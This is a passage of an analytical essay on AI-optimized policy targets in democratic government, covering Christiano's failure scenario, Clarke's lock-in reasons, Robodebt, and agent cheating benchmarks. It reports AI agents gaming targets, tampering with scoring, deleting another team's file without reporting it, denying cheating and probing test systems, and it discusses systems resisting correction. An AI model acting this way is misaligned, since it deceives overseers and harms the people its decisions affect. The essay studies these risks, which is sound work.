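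Governments that faced a greater risk of losing the next election provided less extra money for each new policy. One reason may be that voters notice a new benefit immediately but understaffed offices only later, when another party may be in power. Budgets also grew less where more institutions could block a decision. Having more such institutions makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

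New policies came with more funding when party manifestos gave more space to the welfare state, but not when more citizens named social issues as the most important. Rival parties may be better than ordinary voters at noticing that a law has been passed but not carried out.

The study measures spending rather than staffing, and social budgets include benefit payments as well as the cost of administering them. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues tried to exclude the payments by adjusting for changes in the generosity of benefits and in the number of pensioners and unemployed people, but this adjustment can only be approximate. Officials they interviewed in Ireland, Italy and Portugal, where recent policies had come without extra money, did complain of too few resources. The results did not hold for environmental policy, perhaps because people notice a late benefit payment sooner than a missed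 factory inspection.

Because an unfunded policy is unlikely to improve any outcome, this is stronger evidence against the view that governments optimize outcomes than against the view that they optimize measures of activity, such as the number of promises kept.

### Whether attention follows the figures

There is a good deal of evidence that the news follows indicators too, so governments that respond to the news may still be responding to indicators. Newspapers report the economy fairly accurately. In Fetzer and Garg's data, the number of deaths was one of the strongest predictors of disaster coverage, which rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. Enns argues in *Incarceration Nation* (2016) that Americans became more punitive largely because crime rose and the news reported it. On that account, crime figures did affect policy, but indirectly and with a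 delay.

The reply doesn't weaken the result for disaster relief, because that estimate uses only differences in coverage caused by unrelated events. But it does limit how far the result extends, because most variation in coverage has other causes. When newspapers write more about crime because there is more of it, for example, a government that responds to coverage will often do roughly what it would have done in response to crime figures.

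But news coverage can follow events without following the published figures. Reporters and diplomats can both see a flooded city before anyone has counted the dead, so coverage and relief could rise without the count influencing either. Researchers can separate the effect of the figures from the effect of events only when a figure or its prominence changes while conditions stay almost the same, as with the unemployment milestones.

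Bad figures also attract more attention than good ones, as they do in economic news. Publicizing an improvement may not help a government move on to other issues. In *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives*, Pralle and Thorson (2026) showed people a short news video about either the success or the failure of a public policy. Both versions made the issue seem more important, and the stories of failure also made people more cynical about the government's ability to deal with it. The experiment measured reactions to a single video, and those reactions may fade quickly. If real coverage has the same effect, though, a minister who announces that burglary has fallen will make burglary seem more important to voters, and will find it hard to cut a police budget that was raised after a bad year.

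## Whether AI-optimized targets would spread through democratic government

Leaders often respond to the news, while hospital managers and police commanders work hard to improve the figures their superiors check. An AI system good at improving such figures would therefore appeal to some parts of a government more than others. The best-known argument that such systems would spread treats institutions as much more alike than they are.

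### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will help people pursue goals they can measure quickly more than goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Trial and error is little use if the campaign wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. AI can try far more messages than human campaigners can, so it helps more with winning Bob's vote than with helping him judge Alice.

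Christiano expected the same to happen in public life. Police could use AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. This might improve policing at first, but would eventually mean hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Legislators could use AI to appear to be solving problems, and end up producing increasingly convincing narratives about the state of the country.

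People would correct the early failures by improving the proxies or adding restrictions. Christiano worried more about a later stage, when the systems are too complex for people to judge and officials depend on AI, also given a measurable goal, to make the corrections. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The essay describes how things could go wrong, but in the discussion below it Christiano thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

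For democratic governments, the argument relies on a claim Christiano made only in passing, that institutions already favour easily measured goals. If ministers mostly respond to headlines, a tool that lowers the burglary count is less useful to them. But approval ratings are measurable too, so the argument might imply that governments would use AI for public relations before they used it for policing.

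### The early objections

In 2019, critics of Christiano's argument wrote that people try a new tool on everything, notice where it gives bad answers and keep it only where it works. They drew this lesson from the American mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented a method for finding the best mix of quantities within fixed limits. When he tried it on his own diet, the computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he stopped using the method to plan his meals.

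Dantzig could reject his computer's menu, however, because it was only advice. An agent with authority to act may do harm before anyone checks its work. The vinegar on the menu was also an obvious mistake, whereas people might not notice for years that a system was approving slightly too many unsafe buildings.

The critics also saw no evidence that the effect had begun, although companies were already using machine learning widely. Defenders of the argument pointed to social media feeds optimized for clicks. By late 2026, there is plenty of evidence that AI agents sometimes pursue a measured goal at the expense of the intended one, but most of it comes from tests. There is still little evidence that democratic governments have put such agents in charge of public indicators, so this objection remains fairly strong in the case of government.

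A third objection was that AI needs data as well as a measurable goal, and 70 years of quarterly growth figures provide only 280 data points. Newer models need fewer examples because they already have a great deal of general knowledge. Still, an AI system can't learn by trial and error which budget raises growth, though it can quickly learn which reminder gets patients to turn up.

### How a bad proxy could become locked in

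Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people would not simply stop using systems that pursued the wrong goal, and gave five reasons:

1. *Short-term incentives.* A police chief whose career depends on recorded crime will keep a biased prediction tool if dropping it would make the figure worse.
2. *Regulatory capture.* Companies that profit from the systems will lobby against limits on them.
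3. *Ambiguity.* The figures that AI is improving will look good, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
4. *Dependency.* Once the people who knew how to do the work have gone, an agency can't easily switch the system off.
5. *Opposition.* The systems may act against attempts to change them. One that wanted the fewest complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who don't complain.

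Clarke found precedents for these mechanisms but thought them far from decisive. In one precedent, early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people, and the larger population could not go back to hunting.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned the police example in a comment on Clarke's post. He argued that if a biased tool reduces crime and saves money, people might reasonably prefer it to officers who are also biased, so its continued use would not prove that anyone was unable to abandon it.

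Other critics replied that people can repair a system they depend on. For example, YouTube's recommendations at first favoured whatever got clicks, but the company later changed them to take account of viewers' feedback. These critics argued that the first four reasons might delay a correction, but only the fifth could prevent one permanently. This is a convincing answer to the concern about permanent loss of control, but governments can still do serious harm by correcting systems late, as they have with much simpler software.

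### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2015 the Australian government began testing an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments, later known as Robodebt. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the system counted A$1,000 in every fortnight and flagged them as having hidden earnings while on benefits. They then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

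At its peak the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. The government counted on the savings in its budgets. Departmental lawyers had advised officials in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Tribunals overturned individual debts, but the government did not appeal, which kept those cases out of higher courts whose rulings would have bound it. It abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

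The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. Political pressure for a crackdown grew after news reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were defrauding the benefits system. That year the authority also began using a model that gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

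Both cases differ somewhat from what Christiano described, because Robodebt used a simple average that a clerk could have calculated, and people chose the savings goal. But they show that elected governments will automate a poor proxy when they expect it to bring in money or answer bad headlines, and then defend it for years. They also show that such mistakes can be corrected. In both countries the correction came mainly from outside the agency, and it was easier because the victims had received a demand for money. If an AI system never tells someone about a benefit, that person may not know that anything has gone wrong.

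### What governments use AI for now

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact". The White House had told agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster. The total shows that AI has spread quickly through government, but not how many of these systems have a numerical target.

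An office that issues building permits could use AI in three ways. It could have AI draft letters telling applicants what is missing. It could have AI check plans against zoning rules, as authorities in Los Angeles began to do in 2025 to speed up rebuilding after that year's fires. Or it could give an AI agent an outcome to improve, such as the share of permits issued within ten days, and let the agent decide how. The first two uses can lead to harmful mistakes, but only the third creates an AI-optimized policy proxy, because it gives the AI a figure to improve.

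An office can drift from processing applications to optimizing a number without giving the AI a goal. If managers compare versions of the checking software each month and keep the one that clears the most applications, they are selecting for a high clearance count. Payment by results can have a similar effect. In 2025 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, announced a six-state trial in which companies would use AI to help decide whether certain treatments were necessary, and would earn a share of the money saved when Medicare did not pay. Clinicians had to approve any refusal, but a company would still profit from software that flagged more treatments as unnecessary.

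Ukraine and Estonia have the most ambitious plans. Defense One (2025) reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first vice prime minister, wanted AI to be "the foundation of public administration", with people able to get a service by making one spoken request. In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister backed digital identities for AI agents, which would let them act for people and organizations within set limits and leave a record that others could audit (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). Such identities would make it easier to hold someone responsible for what an agent did, and would also remove one of the practical obstacles to letting agents act.

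According to Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*, Estonia's AI programme aims to double the value of Estonian labour by 2035 and grow the economy by 50% within ten years, which would take about 4.1% growth a year. These are politicians' targets for the programme, not instructions to an AI system.

Citizens' use of AI agents may push governments further toward AI-optimized targets. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, warn that demand could surge as AI makes services easier to use, and that measures against the surge could make access less equal. A council whose monthly appeals rise from 1,000 to 10,000 will be under pressure to let AI answer them, and the number cleared each day will be an obvious way to judge the AI.

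### An agent that approves building permits

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest proposal for giving AI systems outcomes to improve. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia, and Manuel Kilian runs a government technology centre in Berlin. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, they released a fuller version in October 2025, with contributions from more than 20 people working on digital government.

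Ilves and colleagues distinguish using AI to help civil servants with drafting and analysis from what they call "automating for outcomes". In one of their examples, an agent must approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while "rigorously enforcing" zoning and climate standards. The agent would run the whole process and adjust its approach to meet the target, while civil servants would handle exceptions and refine the metrics. They suggest that legislators could eventually set broad goals and leave agents to adjust many of the detailed rules. For example, a city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below a level dangerous to health at the lowest total cost.

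The permit target can conflict with the standards that permits are supposed to meet. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 150 of their plans break the zoning rules. An honest agent can approve at most 850, or 85%, so it will miss the 90% target however fast it works. An agent could reach 90% by reading the rules generously, or by returning 56 of the bad applications as "incomplete" before they count, which leaves 850 approvals out of 944. English hospitals can improve their waiting times in much the same way, by removing people from the list.

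A city could fix this particular problem by asking the agent to decide, rather than approve, 90% of applications within ten days. Ilves and colleagues also want agents to log their reasoning, people to be able to challenge high-risk decisions, and governments to publish error rates and measures of fairness. These safeguards would catch many mistakes. But they also ask whether the right to deal with a human should be absolute or limited by longer waits or a cost. Under those limits, people would have to wait longer or pay for the check that is most likely to reveal a mistake.

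Governments also cannot easily tell how demanding a target can safely be. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point where pushing a proxy further begins to do harm, and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. A city could raise its target gradually and stop when inspections find more faults, but this would only work for harms that appear quickly, such as blocked fire exits, and not for foundations that crack after ten years.

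Officials have little to help them choose a suitable AI agent. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, analysed 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, looking for tests that used realistic, connected tasks from public administration and reported cost and fairness as well as performance. No test met all of these criteria. An agent could therefore score excellently and still mishandle a confused letter from an applicant who has filled in the wrong form.

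The proposal shows ambition, but it is weaker evidence of adoption. Ilves and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment. They also asked why agentic policymaking should succeed when evidence-based policymaking has struggled. The question is reasonable, since a group of American cities adopted only 27% of the nudges they had tested themselves.

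### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents can game a figure, as human staff do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

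The rates differed greatly between models. The rates in the table come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
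| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A government that chose a model on price alone could therefore end up with far more cheating than one that checked these results. If the rates carried over to real work, an agency with 100,000 cases a year would have about 800 instances of cheating with the best model and 62,800 with the worst. The rates may not carry over, because ordinary cases may prompt less cheating than scenarios designed to catch it, while a strict target with penalties could prompt more.

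Tests on harder tasks gave worse results earlier in the year. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested instructions not to cheat on 22 models across 23 such tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after an instruction not to, and cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's own computer systems. Similarly, if a city forbids its AI permit agent from gaming a target in one way, the agent may game it in another.

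The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table support the view that developers correct bad behaviour once they can measure it. They don't prove a trend, because the cybersecurity tests used different models and tasks. Developers now also have a cheating score to improve, and a model could learn to behave well mainly in situations that resemble the test.

The best models' cheating rates are similar to or lower than the share of Chicago classrooms in which teachers seriously cheated each year, which was 4 to 5%. This comparison is rough because the two figures count different things. Teachers cheated separately and in their own ways, while a thousand offices using the same AI model could all make the same dishonest choice on the same day. If someone noticed the problem, one update could fix it in every office.

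### Whether anyone would notice

More capable governments may let the public see less of what goes wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for growth in their AI sectors. These governments may fix mistakes before they hurt anyone, or they may deal with them quietly, so that courts and journalists never hear of them. Niu's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and records of failures also depend on which countries' news their compilers read. But the second explanation would matter a great deal here, because publicity helped end both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal.

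New ministers have often scrapped their predecessors' targets, but they could find AI systems harder to remove. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to explain why, and to show how these systems could even help a bad successor. Before an agency can rely on AI, it has to turn vague laws into a stable procedure that passes some actions and flags others. This makes violations easier to spot now, but it also gives the next government a fixed boundary between passed and flagged actions to explore.

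In a traditional agency, a minister who wants to harass political opponents with tax inspections has to persuade many officers, any of whom might refuse or tell a newspaper. If an AI reviews requests instead, the minister's staff can reword one in private until it passes. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 50 would pass 92% of the time. Peterson finds that making procedures more auditable and more standardized at the same time can therefore increase the danger, once it has deterred the most blatant abuses. The remedies he considers include limiting who can repeatedly probe the system.

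This is a theoretical result, and no government has yet provided a good test of it. It makes Clarke's argument about lock-in more plausible for the public sector, because it doesn't require AI systems to resist anyone. A democratic government that inherited the procedures would struggle to undo them if it had already cut the staff who did the work before.

### Which agencies would adopt AI-optimized targets first

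Adoption looks most likely where managers face penalties and results arrive often. An emergency department that sees 300 patients a day gets about 110,000 results a year, each within hours, while a school with 60 pupils in a tested grade gets 60 results once a year. The hospital can therefore learn much faster which changes improve its figure. It also has a stronger reason to try, because English hospitals have paid fines and their managers have lost jobs over waiting times. English hospitals have already bought software to track patients against the four-hour limit, so an AI agent that decided which patient to move next would be a small step.

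AI-optimized targets should also spread more easily where they fit an existing routine, which helped the nudges that American cities tested. AI will therefore probably spread sooner to work on queues, claims and inspections than to rare decisions, such as whether to build a prison. Politicians often misread or ignore unwelcome performance figures, so a minister is unlikely to let an AI system use such figures to set a budget.

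In the multitask model, AI could have two opposite effects on the work that a target leaves out. In the earlier example, the police chief fights unrewarded fraud out of professional pride, *m*, but stops when the reward for burglary work reaches 2, because the two duties compete for the same hours (γ = 0.5). AI could reduce that competition by making hours less scarce. If γ fell to 0.1, fraud effort would recover from zero to about 0.81. But an AI system that optimizes only the burglary figure has no professional pride, so *m* is zero and fraud gets no effort even when the duties hardly compete.

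Whether an AI system has anything like *m* depends on its training. The best models' low cheating rates suggest that developers can instil some regard for things outside the stated goal, at least when the harm is as obvious as deleting another team's file. Neglecting a duty that nobody has mentioned is a subtler fault, and Gray Swan's test provides less evidence about it. Cheap labour also can't help when duties conflict directly, as when checking a building plan more carefully means approving it later.

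### Approval ratings and messages

A minister who responds mainly to attention has less use for an AI agent that shortens hospital waits by a few minutes, but might be very interested in one that predicts tomorrow's headlines, writes forty versions of an announcement and finds out which one voters like. Christiano's example of Bob and Alice describes this use of AI. Approval is a proxy for serving the public well, and a minister can game that proxy by persuading people that a service has improved.

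Governments already do much of this without AI. The German government commissions polls, and American presidents have timed executive orders for days when other stories dominate the news. AI would make such work cheaper and faster, and governments would rarely need a new law or a public contract to use it. It would also affect policy once advisers began using it to predict which of several policies would be most popular, since better predictions would make it easier for leaders to pander.

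The gains might still be small. In the Metaketa trials, accurate information about politicians barely changed how people voted. AI can tailor messages to each reader, but opposition parties will have the same tools. A government may adopt AI messaging anyway to avoid being the only party without it. This kind of competition fits Clarke's first reason for lock-in.

### Measuring what targets leave out

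AI could also reduce governments' focus on narrow targets by making neglected outcomes measurable. The Bristol eye hospital met its target for first appointments while patients who needed follow-up went blind. Software that reads clinic letters could list every patient whose follow-up is overdue. AI could also compare residents' emergency calls with the crimes police recorded, which inspectors now do only for samples.

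In the multitask example, suppose AI makes fraud work measurable and the government adds a reward of 1 for it on top of the chief's pride, keeping the reward for burglary work at 2. The chief puts 1.33 units of effort into each duty. If fraud work counts triple, the public value is 5.33, up from 2 when the government rewarded only burglary work. The best possible reward for burglary work alone would give 3. Mani and Mukand's model predicts a similar shift without a formal reward if the new figures help voters judge how well the government is doing.

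Caputo hopes for something similar in the oversight of government. American courts and legislators often check whether an agency followed the right procedure because they can't judge the substance of its decision. Changing a single air-quality limit took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. AI could help judges find and test the assumptions a decision depends on. Caputo would require agencies to document each AI system they use and to treat a major update to it as a rule change. Agencies would have to audit the system to earn deference from courts. He thinks current technology could support these reforms, but he calls using AI to check the substance of decisions more speculative.

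Governments will adopt better measures only if someone in charge wants them. A minister who won't pay for inspectors because they make the figures look worse has the same reason not to buy software that would do so. If agencies reward staff for results on the new measures, people will game those too. A politician with fifty indicators can also more easily find one that supports a decision already made. An independent auditor could avoid some of these problems by keeping the measure out of any target and checking it at unpredictable times, as Chicago did when it retested its pupils.

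### A forecast by policy area

The table gives a forecast for established democracies up to 2030. A *strong* pull means that most large agencies in the area would use AI to choose actions or decide cases to improve the figure. A *moderate* pull means that a substantial minority would, and a *weak* pull means that hardly any would. These forecasts are judgements based on the evidence above, so each comes with an observation that would show it was wrong.

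| Policy area | Likely proxy | Expected pull | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital waits | Share of patients seen within the limit | Strong | Hospitals that face penalties for long waits are no likelier than others to let AI set the order of treatment |
| Benefit claims | Claims cleared, money recovered | Strong | Most agencies use AI only for drafting, or judge it mainly by how many wrong decisions it prevents |
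| Government messages | Approval ratings | Strong | Inquiries or released records show that ministers' offices rarely change a message after testing it with AI |
| Building permits | Share decided on time | Moderate | Even cities with legal deadlines and long backlogs use AI only to check plans |
| Policing | Recorded crime, response times | Moderate | Forces with Compstat-style meetings don't use AI to direct officers towards these figures |
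| Schools | Pass rates | Moderate | Schools at risk of sanctions are no likelier than others to use AI to pick out pupils near the pass mark |
| Growth and jobs | Quarterly growth, unemployment | Weak | A finance ministry lets AI adjust taxes or spending to reach a growth target |
| Disaster preparedness | Estimated damage prevented | Weak | Several governments let AI allocate flood-defence money to maximize this estimate |

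Adoption alone would not prove harm, but the measure Eckhouse used could test for it in policing. If police call a larger share of reported rapes unfounded after their forces adopt AI, but not a larger share of reported car thefts, the AI is probably helping to hide crime. In schools, gains on the official test that don't appear on other tests would be a similar warning.

The forecast for benefit claims is the most likely to be too high. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal cost governments a lot of money, and the Dutch scandal also brought down a cabinet. Ministers who remember them may insist that a person decide each case. A new scandal could have the same effect in other areas. The forecast for messages is the hardest to check because governments seldom reveal how they chose their wording, whereas they publish hospital waiting times every month.
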